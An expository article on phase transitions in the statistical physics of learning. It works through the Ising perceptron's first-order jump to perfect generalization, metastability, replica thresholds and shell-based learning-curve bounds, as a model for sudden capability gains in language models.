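# Phase transitions in the statistical mechanics of learning as a model for capability jumps

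## Phase transitions in physics and the statistical treatment of learning

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of a large system as an outside condition such as temperature passes a particular value. Examples include water boiling and a heated magnet losing its magnetism. Since the 1980s physicists have applied the mathematics of such changes to neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. They found that some idealized networks go abruptly from poor to good performance when the number of training examples crosses a threshold.

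The subject has drawn new attention because some abilities of large language models, the networks that learn to predict text, also seem to appear suddenly. One much-studied case is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B it predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that induction heads formed in a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same window. It calls such events phase transitions, in a deliberately broad sense. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the whole training run of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion weights,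 with the number of training steps playing the role that temperature plays for water. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for a small network in which the type of transition can be calculated. It also notes a continuing dispute over whether sudden gains in large models are real or result from how researchers score them.

Physicists define "phase transition" more narrowly than most of this literature does. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, warn that computer scientists and engineers use the term for many things that physicists would not call phase transitions. Whether the sudden gains of neural networks qualify depends on what the strict definition requires.

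### Water and a magnet

As water is heated at ordinary pressure, its density changes very little until 100 °C, where it drops by a factor of about 1,600 as the liquid turns to steam. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity varied from outside the system. Density is the order parameter, a measured quantity used to identify which phase a large system is in. A transition is called first-order if the order parameter jumps.

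The jump in density between liquid and vapour gets smaller at higher pressures, where boiling happens at higher temperatures. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, recounts how Thomas Andrews, working with carbon dioxide, discovered in 1869 that the jump vanishes at a critical point. For carbon dioxide, this point is at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres. Above that temperature, the fluid goes from dense to thin without a phase transition.

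A magnet shows the other main type. Physicists often study it through the Ising model, in which each atom carries a "spin" that points either up (+1) or down (−1) and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The order parameter is the magnetization m, the average of all the spins. At high temperature ups and downs cancel and m is zero. Below a critical temperature T_c most spins line up in one direction, even when no outside magnetic field pushes them. In the simplest theory, which lets each spin respond to the average of its neighbours, m solves the equation

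m = tanh(m T_c / T).

Above T_c the only solution is m = 0. Below T_c there are two more, equal in size and opposite in sign, which grow quickly from zero as the temperature falls. Their size is about 0.17 at one per cent below T_c and about 0.53 at ten per cent below. A transition like this, where the order parameter m changes without a jump but its curve has a corner at T_c, is called continuous.

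Both types follow from one rule about probabilities. In a system at temperature T (measured in units of energy), an arrangement of the spins with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so low-energy arrangements are individually the likeliest. But many arrangements share the same magnetization, and their number matters too. If there are e^S of them, where S is the entropy, their combined probability is proportional to

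e^S × e^(−E/T) = e^(−(E − TS)/T).

The quantity E − TS is the free energy. The observed magnetization is the one with the lowest free energy, because the spin arrangements that produce it have the greatest combined probability. At low temperature the energy term dominates and the spins align. At high temperature the entropy term dominates, and the magnetization disappears because far more arrangements are mixed than aligned.

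The free energy can be drawn as a curve above the order parameter, with valleys where it is low. At the magnet's continuous transition, a single valley at zero flattens and then splits into two, which gradually move apart. At a first-order transition, there are two separate valleys from the start, with a ridge between them. As the control parameter changes, one valley sinks relative to the other, and when it becomes the deeper of the two, the lowest point of the curve jumps to it.

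A system in the valley that has become the higher one must cross the ridge to leave, which may take very long. This is why clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C and a magnet can keep pointing against a weak field. Such a state is called metastable: a lower valley exists, but the system escapes to it only slowly. The metastable state is certain to end only when the control parameter reaches the spinodal point, where the higher valley disappears. The observed jump can therefore come after the other valley has become the lower one, and at a different value of the control parameter when it is being raised than when it is being lowered. Continuous transitions have a different delay, called critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to settle as it nears the transition.

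### Why a sharp jump needs an infinite system

Strictly, no finite object has a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the argument for the Ising model. All of its equilibrium properties follow from the partition function

Z = Σ e^(−E/T),

a sum with one term for every arrangement of the spins, whose logarithm gives the free energy of the system as a whole: F = −T ln Z. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm. A jump or a corner can arise only when the number of terms is infinite. Physicists were slow to agree on this. At a meeting in 1937 the audience could not settle whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

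A phase transition becomes sharper as the number of particles, N, grows. If two phases differ in free energy by 0.001 T per particle, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(−0.001 N). For N = 100 the ratio is 0.90, and the system spends nearly equal time in both phases. For N = 1,000,000 it is e^(−1000), and in practice the less favourable phase never appears. The range of the control parameter over which both phases have appreciable probability shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It shrinks to a point in the thermodynamic limit, where system size grows without bound while ratios such as density stay fixed.

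Kadanoff estimates that a cubic centimetre of air holds roughly 10^20 particles, so the rounding of an everyday transition is too fine to see. The definition is still useful because it distinguishes rapid changes that get steeper without limit as the system grows from those that stay rounded at any size, which Zdeborová and Krzakala, following standard usage, call crossovers. A steep curve measured at only one system size could be either.

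### A perceptron with a teacher

To apply these ideas to learning, physicists needed a network simple enough to solve. Most of the early theory concerns the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced around 1960. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights define a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

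The usual test of such a network is the teacher-and-student set-up, which Biehl (2021) describes in detail in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights w* and labels P randomly drawn inputs. A second perceptron, the student, has adjustable weights w and must find the teacher's rule from those labelled examples alone. The arrangement is artificial, but it lets the theorist set the difficulty of the rule exactly and compare what the student learns with the correct rule. The inputs have no structure, because every component is an independent random number with the same mean and variance. Biehl calls this a worst case in a sense, since only the labels carry information, whereas real data tend to fall into clusters that partly indicate the right classes.

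The main control parameter is the load,

α = P/N,

the number of training examples divided by the number of adjustable weights. A student with 1,000 weights and 2,000 examples has a load of 2. The ratio matters more than P itself because, as Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found, the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights if the error is to fall by a definite amount in a very large network.

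The order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher,

R = (1/N) Σ w_i w*_i,

where the sum runs over all N weights and both sets of weights have been scaled so that their squares add up to N. With that scaling R is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 0 when student and teacher are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

What users of a network care about is the generalization error ε, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source. For the perceptron it depends on R alone. Student and teacher disagree exactly when an input falls in the wedge between their two boundaries. Random inputs point in all directions equally often, so the chance of landing in the wedge is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π:

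ε = (1/π) arccos R.

An unrelated student (R = 0) is wrong half the time, which is chance level. The error falls to one third at an overlap of 0.5, about 14 per cent at 0.9, and 4.5 per cent at 0.99. A jump in R is therefore also a jump in performance. R summarizes the N weights in a single number, as the magnetization does for the individual spins.

### Training as sampling at a temperature

The theory still needs an energy and a temperature. For the energy it takes the training error, counted as the number of training examples that the student gets wrong. It then supposes that training produces a student at random, with probability

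P(w) = e^(−E(w)/T) / Z,

where E(w) is the number of mistakes made by a student with weights w. This is Gibbs learning. The temperature has nothing to do with heat; it sets how much the training tolerates mistakes. At T = 1 a weight setting with one extra mistake is 37 per cent as likely as its rival, and at T = 0.2 less than one per cent as likely. At T = 0 only settings with the fewest possible mistakes remain, and at infinite temperature the examples have no influence.

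A simple procedure produces students with these probabilities. It makes a small change to one weight and counts the mistakes again. If the count has not risen, it keeps the change. If the count has risen by ΔE, it keeps the change only with probability e^(−ΔE/T). After enough repetitions, the weights follow the formula, whatever their starting point. This may take a very large number of repetitions, for the same reason that supercooled water stays liquid.

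With this in place the terms correspond one to one.

| Term in physics | In a magnet | In a learning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating parts | Spins | The student's weights |
| Control parameter | Temperature or outside field | Load α, or the temperature of training |
| Order parameter | Magnetization m | Overlap R |
| Energy | Energy of misaligned neighbours | Number of mistakes on the training examples |
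| Entropy | Logarithm of the number of spin arrangements with a given m | Logarithm of the number of weight settings with a given R |
| Thermodynamic limit | Infinitely many spins | N and P both infinite, with α fixed |
| Metastable state | Magnet pointing against a weak field | Poor student that further training improves only very slowly |

The free energy takes an especially plain form when the training temperature is very high and the examples are correspondingly numerous. Biehl sums this limit up as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". The examples then cover the possible inputs so thoroughly that the error on them equals the generalization error, and the free energy per weight is

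f(R) = α ε(R) − T s(R),

with s(R) the entropy per weight. The first term is lowest at R = 1 and gains force as examples accumulate. The second favours R = 0, because almost all possible students are nearly unrelated to the teacher: with 10,000 weights, a student picked blindly has an overlap of around 0.01 in size. Learning is a contest between the two terms. If f(R) has one valley that slides towards R = 1 as α grows, the student improves smoothly. If it has two valleys that exchange rank, the student improves by a jump, as happens when each weight can only be +1 or −1.

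Gibbs learning is a convenient substitute for real training, but it differs in important ways. Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and they stop long before anyone could show that the network has reached equilibrium. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, report that effective training methods do not sample the possible solutions evenly and seem biased towards ones that generalize well. The equilibrium theory is more reliable as a description of what can be inferred from the examples. Zdeborová and Krzakala note that the same exponential formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities using data. When the student knows how the teacher produced the data, sampling at the matching temperature gives the best possible inference.

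Unlike in a simple magnet, the energy in learning depends on a random set of examples, which stays fixed while the weights vary. Physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder and study it in spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms have irregular interactions frozen in place. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) explains that the examples correspond to the frozen interactions and the weights to the spins. The calculation therefore requires two averages, first over the weights for one set of examples and then over all the sets the student might have received. The second average is meaningful because quantities such as R are self-averaging, meaning that in a very large network nearly every set of examples gives the same value.

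Physicists average ln Z rather than Z because a rare training set can dominate the mean of Z. If 99 training sets in a hundred give Z = 1 and the last gives Z = 1,000,000, the mean of Z is about 10,000, which is far from the value for any of them. The mean of ln Z is 0.14, close to the 0 that almost all of them have. Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, so the replica method averages Z^n instead, which for a whole number n describes n copies of the student trained on the same examples. It then treats n as continuous and lets it shrink to zero. Ordinary mathematics doesn't guarantee that this last step is valid, so the result is not a proof, and Advani and colleagues call the method "powerful, if non-rigorous". Its record is good, however. Gabrié and colleagues note that mathematicians confirmed the whole replica picture in 2018 for a perceptron whose student is given the process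 that generates the teacher's weights and labels.

### From memory to learning

The application of statistical physics to neural networks began in 1982 with John Hopfield's model of memory, in which N connected units store patterns and recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved the model with the replica method a few years later. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes their finding that recall is very good up to about 0.14 N random patterns and then drops discontinuously to nothing. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner held the patterns fixed and measured what share of all possible weight settings would store them. For a perceptron with continuous weights, that share shrinks to zero at a load of 2 patterns per weight, a limit already implicit in a counting formula that Ludwig Schläfli published in 1852. For weights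 of ±1 the limit is about 0.83. Gardner's patterns had random labels, so there was no rule to learn. Replacing these with labels from a teacher made her method a theory of learning. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, studied a perceptron that outputs its weighted sum and found a transition to perfect generalization at a load of 1, with critical slowing down nearby. Gardner and Bernard Derrida in 1989, and Géza Györgyi and Sompolinsky's group in 1990, found a transition to perfect generalization in the perceptron with weights of ±1. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved rigorously that it occurs. Seung and colleagues worked out in 1992 which kinds of network should learn gradually and which could jump, and Timothy Watkin, Albrecht Rau and Biehl published a long review of the field in 1993.

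## The jump to perfect generalization in a perceptron with two-valued weights

The simplest network that learns by a jump is the perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Physicists call it the Ising perceptron because its weights take the same two values as the spins of the Ising model. The teacher's weights are also limited to +1 and −1, so one of the student's possible weight settings matches the teacher's exactly. In the limit of high training temperature, a few lines of calculus are enough to find where the jump occurs and how large it is. Seung and colleagues worked out this limit in 1992, and Kinzel gives a short version of the calculation.

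### Counting students by their overlap

The calculation needs the entropy first, which means counting how many students have a given overlap with the teacher. If k of the student's N weights have the wrong sign, the sum that defines the overlap contains N − k terms of +1 and k terms of −1. The overlap is therefore

R = 1 − 2k/N.

The number of students with exactly k wrong weights is the binomial coefficient N!/(k!(N − k)!). Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, compare the students to the layers of an onion with the teacher at the centre. For N = 20 the first layer holds 20 students, each with one wrong weight, and the second holds 190. The tenth layer, where half the weights are wrong and R = 0, holds 184,756. In a very large network the logarithm of the number of students in a layer, divided by N, approaches

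s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

(Kinzel's printed formula has the wrong sign in front of the bracket.) This entropy per weight falls from ln 2, or about 0.69, at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's weight setting remains.

The energy term is simpler: in this limit it is the load times the generalization error, (1/π) arccos R. Dividing the free energy per weight by T leaves its valleys where they were and gives

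f(R)/T = (x/π) arccos R − s(R), where x = α/T.

The load and the temperature now appear only through their ratio x, the control parameter. A student trained at ten times the temperature therefore needs ten times as many examples to reach the same result. The thresholds below are values of x, which must be multiplied by the temperature to give the number of examples per weight. At T = 100, x = 1.7 means 170 examples per weight.

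### Two valleys and a tie

A valley or a ridge of the free energy has zero slope. The slope of arccos R is −1/√(1 − R²), and the slope of s(R) is −artanh R, where artanh R = ½ ln[(1 + R)/(1 − R)]. Setting the total slope to zero gives

x = π √(1 − R²) artanh R.

The right-hand side is zero at R = 0, rises to a maximum of 2.08 near R = 0.83, and falls back to zero at R = 1. For any x between zero and 2.08, two values of R therefore satisfy the equation. The smaller one is a local minimum of the free energy, and the larger one is a local maximum. Beyond that maximum, the free energy falls until R = 1, the largest possible overlap. This endpoint is a second local minimum, where the student makes no mistakes.

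The student in the first valley performs poorly, though it improves as examples accumulate. At x = 1 its overlap is 0.32 and it gets 39 per cent of new examples wrong. At x = 1.5 its overlap is 0.50 and it gets a third of them wrong.

In the perfect valley, f(R)/T is zero for every x because both the error and the entropy vanish there. The poor valley is therefore lower as long as its value is negative. That value rises from −0.24 at x = 1 to −0.06 at x = 1.5 and reaches zero at x = 1.696, which Kinzel gives as 1.69. At this x, the poor student has an overlap of 0.58 and an error of 0.30. Just above it, the free energy is lowest at R = 1, so the equilibrium error drops abruptly from 0.30 to zero, which makes the transition first-order.

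The change becomes sharper as N grows, as in any first-order transition. Raising x from 1.696 to 1.75 makes the perfect state about ten million times as probable as the poor one for a student with 1,000 weights, but only about five times as probable for a student with 100.

### Lagging behind the transition

Beyond x = 1.69, the poor valley remains as a metastable state. It disappears at x = 2.08, its spinodal point, where it merges with the ridge and the equation for zero slope no longer has a solution. A very large student that starts from random weights and receives more and more examples therefore shows no visible change at x = 1.69. Its error keeps falling slowly, to 24 per cent at x = 2.0 and 19 per cent at x = 2.08, and then drops to zero.

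The curve is different when examples are removed from a student that already has the teacher's weights. This student stays perfect as x falls past 2.08 and then past 1.69. Between these two values, training leads to the poor state from a random start and to the perfect state from a start close enough to the teacher. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The hysteresis loop is lopsided here because the perfect valley has no spinodal point of its own. Below x = 1.69 it is the higher valley, but a ridge separates it from the poor valley at every x above zero.

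The height of the ridge determines how long a finite student lags. At the tie, the ridge top lies at R = 0.96, where f(R)/T is 0.055 higher than in either valley. A student that changes one weight at a time must therefore pass through values of R whose combined probability is lower than the valleys' by a factor of e^(−0.055 N). That factor is about 1/250 for 100 weights and about 10^(−24) for 1,000. At x = 2.0, the climb out of the poor valley is only 0.005 per weight, and the factor for 1,000 weights is about 1/220. So a small student can cross soon after the tie, while a large one crosses only when x is close to 2.08. A sudden improvement in a large network of this kind probably marks the end of the metastable state, well after the perfect state became more probable.

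### Why the weights must be discrete

The perfect valley owes its existence to the way energy and entropy behave close to R = 1. Let δ = 1 − R be the small distance from a perfect overlap. The two terms of the free energy are then approximately

(x/π)√(2δ) for the energy, and (δ/2) ln(2e/δ) for the entropy.

As δ goes to zero, the square root in the energy term shrinks much more slowly than the entropy term. At x = 1 and δ = 0.001, the energy term is 0.014 and the entropy term is 0.004. Close enough to the teacher, the penalty for mistakes therefore outweighs the gain in the number of available students, however small x is, so R = 1 is always at least a local minimum.

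A student with a single wrong weight shows the same thing. With N = 1,000, changing the sign of one weight turns the whole weight vector by 3.6 degrees, and the student then gets 2.0 per cent of new examples wrong. At x = 1.69, those mistakes make it only e^(−34) times as probable as the perfect student. There are 1,000, or e^(6.9), such students, so together they are about e^(−27) times as probable as the perfect student. For the nearly 500,000 students with two wrong weights, the combined factor is even smaller, about e^(−35).

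A student with 1,000 weights cannot have an error between zero and 0.020, because no weight setting lies between the teacher and its nearest neighbours. This gap is about 2/(π√N) for N weights, so it shrinks to zero as the network grows. It is therefore distinct from the jump at the transition, where the drop from 0.30 to zero stays the same size in the thermodynamic limit.

Now let the student's weights vary continuously, with only their total length fixed. Possible students fill the surface of a sphere in N dimensions, and the entropy measures area instead of a number of separate settings. The area available at overlap R is proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2) for large N, so apart from a constant

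s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²).

This falls to minus infinity as R approaches 1. The students very close to the teacher occupy so small a share of the sphere that the free energy rises without limit near R = 1, and the perfect valley is gone. Setting the slope to zero now gives a single solution for every x, with the error

ε = (1/π) arctan(π/x).

There is no ridge, and the single valley moves steadily towards the teacher. For large x the formula becomes ε ≈ 1/x, so at a fixed temperature the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, Martin and Mahoney (2017) obtain the same 1/α decline for a student that makes no training mistakes, by weighing the number of students at each level of error against their chance of fitting the examples. The table compares the two kinds of student in the high-temperature limit.

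| x = α/T | Error with ±1 weights, poor valley | Error with ±1 weights, lowest valley | Error with continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.450 |
| 1.0 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.402 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.358 |
| 2.0 | 0.238 (metastable) | 0 | 0.320 |
| 3.0 | No such valley | 0 | 0.257 |
| 10 | No such valley | 0 | 0.097 |

At small x the restriction to ±1 hardly helps, and the two students' errors differ by less than one percentage point up to x = 1. The restriction helps later, once the examples have ruled out so many alternatives that the exact answer outweighs all the approximate ones together. A student with continuous weights never gets that benefit, even if the teacher's weights are ±1, because there are always slightly wrong settings arbitrarily close to the right one. Practical networks train with weights that vary almost continuously, so a jump in one of them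 needs some other cause.

Discrete weights are not sufficient on their own either. The square root in the energy comes from the perceptron's all-or-nothing output: the error is proportional to the angle between the weight vectors, and the angle grows like √δ. Suppose instead that the network outputs its weighted sum, suitably scaled, and that the energy is half the squared difference from the teacher's output. The average cost per example is then 1 − R, which near the teacher is smaller than the entropy gain. The free energy has a single valley at

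R = tanh x,

and the student approaches the teacher smoothly, without reaching R = 1 at any finite x. Seung et al., in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, found that this network does have a first-order transition at low temperatures, but it leads from poor to good generalization, after which the error decays exponentially. With the all-or-nothing output, they found a jump to perfect generalization at all temperatures.

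### Training without mistakes

The high-temperature limit is convenient, but it describes a student that tolerates many mistakes and receives an enormous number of examples. In the opposite limit, T = 0, a Gibbs student picks at random among all the weight settings that make no mistakes on the training examples. The teacher's weights are always one such setting.

Each new example eliminates the students that answer it wrongly. Eliminating every student except the teacher takes a load of at least 1, which *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) describes as a simple counting bound. The teacher's N weights are N unknown bits, and each example's label carries at most one bit. In practice the labels carry less, because a student that has learned something can partly predict the next answer.

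Replica calculations put the threshold at α ≈ 1.245, about a quarter above the minimum. Györgyi found this transition in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, which combined analysis with simulations. Here α is the ordinary ratio of examples to weights, so a student with 1,000 weights needs about 1,245 examples.

At zero temperature, the jump occurs when the entropy of the other error-free students falls to that of the teacher. The teacher and these students all make no training errors, so their energy is zero and only the number of students matters. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), there are exponentially many solutions below the threshold, while above it the typical problem has only the teacher. If a student with 1,000 weights still has e^(50) error-free settings to choose from, the chance of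 picking the teacher's is negligible, and a random choice is almost certain to be a poor one. The error therefore stays well above zero until no other error-free settings remain.

The threshold is difficult to calculate because the number of survivors varies greatly from one training set to another. A student with generalization error ε answers P examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^P. Multiplying this by the number of students with that error gives the average number of survivors among them. But a few unusual training sets inflate this average, so it gives only an upper bound of 1.448 on the threshold, which Haussler and colleagues recount. The replica method, which averages the logarithm of the number of survivors, gives a lower value of 1.245.

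The simpler high-temperature theory nevertheless gets the main features right. Seung and colleagues compared it with the replica theory and found that it predicts generalization very well for single-layer perceptrons when the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly. In their Monte Carlo simulations, which train the student by random trial changes to its weights, the approximate formulas were quantitatively accurate at high temperature and qualitatively correct at low temperature.

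### Checking every possible student

For small networks, a computer can test every weight setting against the examples, which avoids both the approximations and the problem of getting stuck. Haussler and colleagues report that such enumerations, for networks of up to 32 weights, are consistent with a jump at 1.245. A network of 32 weights has 2^32 settings, or about 4.3 billion, and each additional weight doubles the number to test.

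At N = 32 the transition is gradual, spread over roughly a doubling of the data. A load of 1.245 corresponds to 40 examples at this size. The survival formula gives an average of about 160 wrong students left after 32 examples, 9 after 40 and 0.03 after 64. The smallest nonzero error is also large, because a student with one wrong weight out of 32 gets 11 per cent of new examples wrong. Enumerations of this kind can confirm the general shape of the learning curve and that nothing in the theory fails badly when N is finite, but they cannot determine the infinite-size threshold to three decimals.

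*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* gives stronger, mathematical support. It derives the best achievable error for this perceptron from its general results and finds that the error drops discontinuously to zero at α ≈ 1.249. This differs slightly from 1.245, presumably for numerical reasons, since both figures refer to the same transition.

### The frozen state beyond the threshold

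Once the load exceeds 1.245, the examples determine the teacher's weights, but a student may still fail to find them. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for an intermediate range of loads, the perfect state coexists with a metastable spin-glass state. In a spin glass, the spins freeze into one of many irregular arrangements that have similar energies and are separated by high energy barriers. Students in this state make few training mistakes and have most of their weights right, but they still get many new examples wrong. To improve, such a student would have to change many weights, and most of the intermediate steps would increase its mistakes.

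In the spin-glass state, the student is stuck near one particular setting, which depends on where it started. In the metastable state at high temperature, the poorly generalizing student moves freely among a huge number of similar settings, and only the ridge near the teacher holds it back. Martin and Mahoney reproduce a map of the Ising perceptron, with load on one axis and temperature on the other, that shows regions of poor and perfect generalization, a spin-glass region and several metastable ones. The corresponding map for continuous weights has a single phase, in which the error changes smoothly.

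The threshold of 1.245 is therefore the load at which the data suffice to identify the rule, and an actual training method may need more data. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the problem at least for loads outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5, and the threshold is near the middle of that window.

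## Which learning problems jump and which improve smoothly

Whether a perceptron learns by a jump depends on how many students lie close to the teacher. In 1994 Haussler and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a rigorous theory for any learning problem with a finite number of possible rules. The theory needs neither a temperature nor the replica method, but it gives only an upper limit on the error.

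### Sorting hypotheses by their error

The learner has a finite set of hypotheses, each a rule that answers yes or no to every input. One of them is the target, the correct rule. The learner sees m random examples (written P in earlier sections) with their correct answers and may pick any hypothesis that agrees with all of them. As before, a hypothesis with generalization error ε survives m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance of surviving 50 examples is about 0.5 per cent at an error of 0.1 and about 60 per cent at an error of 0.01.

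Haussler and colleagues group hypotheses with the same error into shells. If the shell at error ε has Q members, then on average Q(1 − ε)^m of them survive m training examples. The sum of these averages over all shells above some error level is an upper limit on the probability that any hypothesis in those shells survives. When the sum is tiny, the hypothesis the learner picks almost certainly has an error at or below that level.

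In a large problem of size N, such as a perceptron with N weights, the number of hypotheses in a shell typically grows exponentially, as e^(N s(ε)). With m = αN examples, the average number of survivors at error ε is then

e^(N[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

Exponentially many hypotheses survive at that error if the bracket is positive, and practically none if it is negative. The sign depends on which of two curves is higher at that error, the entropy curve s(ε) or the energy curve −α ln(1 − ε), which starts at zero and rises almost in a straight line with slope α. To the right of their last crossing, the energy curve is higher and practically none survive, so the error at that crossing is an upper bound for every learner that fits all its examples. More examples make the energy curve steeper and move the crossing to the left.

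### One jump, two jumps or a skipped stage

If the entropy curve is flat, the crossing moves smoothly towards ε = 0 as the load α increases. At s = ln 2, the highest possible value for a set of 2^N hypotheses, the crossing is at ε = 1 − 2^(−1/α), which is close to 0.69/α at large loads.

A single hump gives a different result if it falls steeply enough towards zero error. The crossing starts on the right side of the hump, where the error is high, and moves slowly left, up the slope and over the top. The energy curve then becomes so steep that it passes above the whole hump. The only remaining crossing is at ε = 0, so the bound jumps to zero.

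Two humps can produce two jumps. The arithmetic is easiest when the hypotheses are concentrated at a few error levels, as in this made-up example.

| Error of the group | Number of hypotheses | Load at which the group disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | e^(0.6N) | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | e^(0.3N) | 1.04 |
| 0.10 | e^(0.2N) | 1.90 |

If only the first group and the target exist, the bound stays at 0.40 up to a load of 1.17 and then drops to zero. Adding the group at 0.10 produces two jumps, from 0.40 to 0.10 at a load of 1.17 and from 0.10 to zero at 1.90. Adding the middle group changes nothing, because its members are all eliminated by a load of 1.04, when worse hypotheses still survive. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. If the middle group had e^(0.4N) members, it would survive until a load of 1.39, and the bound would pause at 0.25 before falling to 0.10. With broad humps instead of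 narrow groups, the bound falls slowly between jumps.

How a learner finally approaches perfect generalization depends on the entropy curve near zero error ε, where the energy curve is approximately αε. Haussler and colleagues classify the ways this can happen, and their classification is simple when the target is among the hypotheses.

| Entropy curve near ε = 0 | Bound on the error at large loads |
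|---|---|
| Proportional to √ε | Falls as 1/α² |
| ε ln(1/ε) | Falls exponentially, as e^(−α) |
| cε, bending downwards | Reaches zero continuously at α = c |
| Shrinks faster than ε | Jumps to zero |

The perceptron with ±1 weights belongs in the last row. According to Martin and Mahoney, its entropy near zero error behaves like (π²/2) ε² ln(1/ε).

### The bound for two-valued weights

The entropy curve for this perceptron has a single peak of ln 2 at an error of 0.5. The energy curve passes through this peak at a load of 1, so up to that load the theory's error bound is no better than chance. The bound falls to 0.43 at a load of 1.2 and 0.32 at 1.4. At a load of 1.448 the two curves touch for the last time, at an error of about 0.25, and the bound drops from that error to zero.

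The curves also cross on the left-hand side of the hump, at an error of 0.19 when the load is 1.4. At that load, all surviving students except the teacher itself have errors between 0.19 and 0.32. As the load rises, this band narrows and disappears at a load of 1.448, without ever reaching zero error. The learner cannot approach the teacher gradually because the examples have already eliminated the students that are nearly right.

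Baum and Lyuu gave the first rigorous proof of perfect generalization, at a load of 2.0821, although their numerical results suggested that 1.5 would be enough. In 1992 *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, by Lyuu and Rivin, lowered the figure to 1.44797. Above this load, the expected number of wrong students that fit every training example shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and below it that number grows exponentially. So 1.448 is the exact threshold for the average number of these students, but the threshold for a typical training set is the lower replica value of 1.245.

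The jump in the bound also depends on whether the student can match the teacher. Haussler and colleagues considered a teacher whose weights are all +1 and students that must have at least a certain share of −1 weights. The learner now picks the student that makes the fewest mistakes. The bound jumps only if the lowest attainable error is below 0.01224, which corresponds to about one forced wrong weight in 2,700, and above that value it falls smoothly. When the mismatch comes from noise in the inputs instead, the bound jumps if the lowest attainable error is below 0.01969, and it drops to a small error instead of zero. These limits apply to the bound, and the true curve could lose its jump at a different point.

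### Smooth bounds that hold for every problem

Most computer scientists know learning curves from another theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. It describes a set of hypotheses by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. If the target is among the hypotheses, the error after m examples is at most about d/m, apart from logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the error exceeds the lowest error any of them can attain by at most about √(d/m). Both bounds are smooth curves and hold for any target and any source of inputs.

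In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989), Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved that the number of examples a learner needs grows at least as fast as d/ε if it must work for every source of inputs. The known upper bound is larger only by a factor of about ln(1/ε), so no guarantee this general can be much better.

But a bound that holds for every source of data need not have the same shape as the learning curve for any one source. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) points out that such bounds describe only the upper envelope of the learning curves for all possible sources. The envelope could be smooth even if each source produced a jump at a different number of examples. Martin and Mahoney likewise note that a smooth upper bound does not imply that the quantity under it is smooth.

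Ignoring the shells can greatly increase the number of examples a bound requires. A simpler bound treats every hypothesis with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights of ±1, the smallest error a wrong student can have is 0.020, and the simpler bound falls below that only after about 35,000 examples. The shell theory predicts perfect generalization at about 1,448 examples in a large network of this size. In general, the required number of examples is proportional to N^(3/2) under the simpler bound and to N under the shell theory.

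*A Theory of Universal Learning* shows that when the source of data stays fixed and the target is among the hypotheses, the error can fall in only three ways as the number of examples m grows: exponentially, in proportion to 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. Jumps are missing from this list because the theory fixes the set of hypotheses and lets m grow without limit. In a ±1 perceptron of fixed size, the error falls exponentially, because the last wrong students to be ruled out are those closest to the teacher, and their chance of remaining falls exponentially with m. The error jumps only when the network and the number of examples grow together.

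### When a jump in the bound is real

Haussler and colleagues prove that for the ±1 perceptron above a load of 1.448, any learner that fits its examples has zero error, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. They say explicitly that a jump in their upper bound does not prove that the error itself jumps. The error could in principle reach zero gradually below that load. The evidence that it jumps comes from the replica calculations, the enumerations and the later mathematical results.

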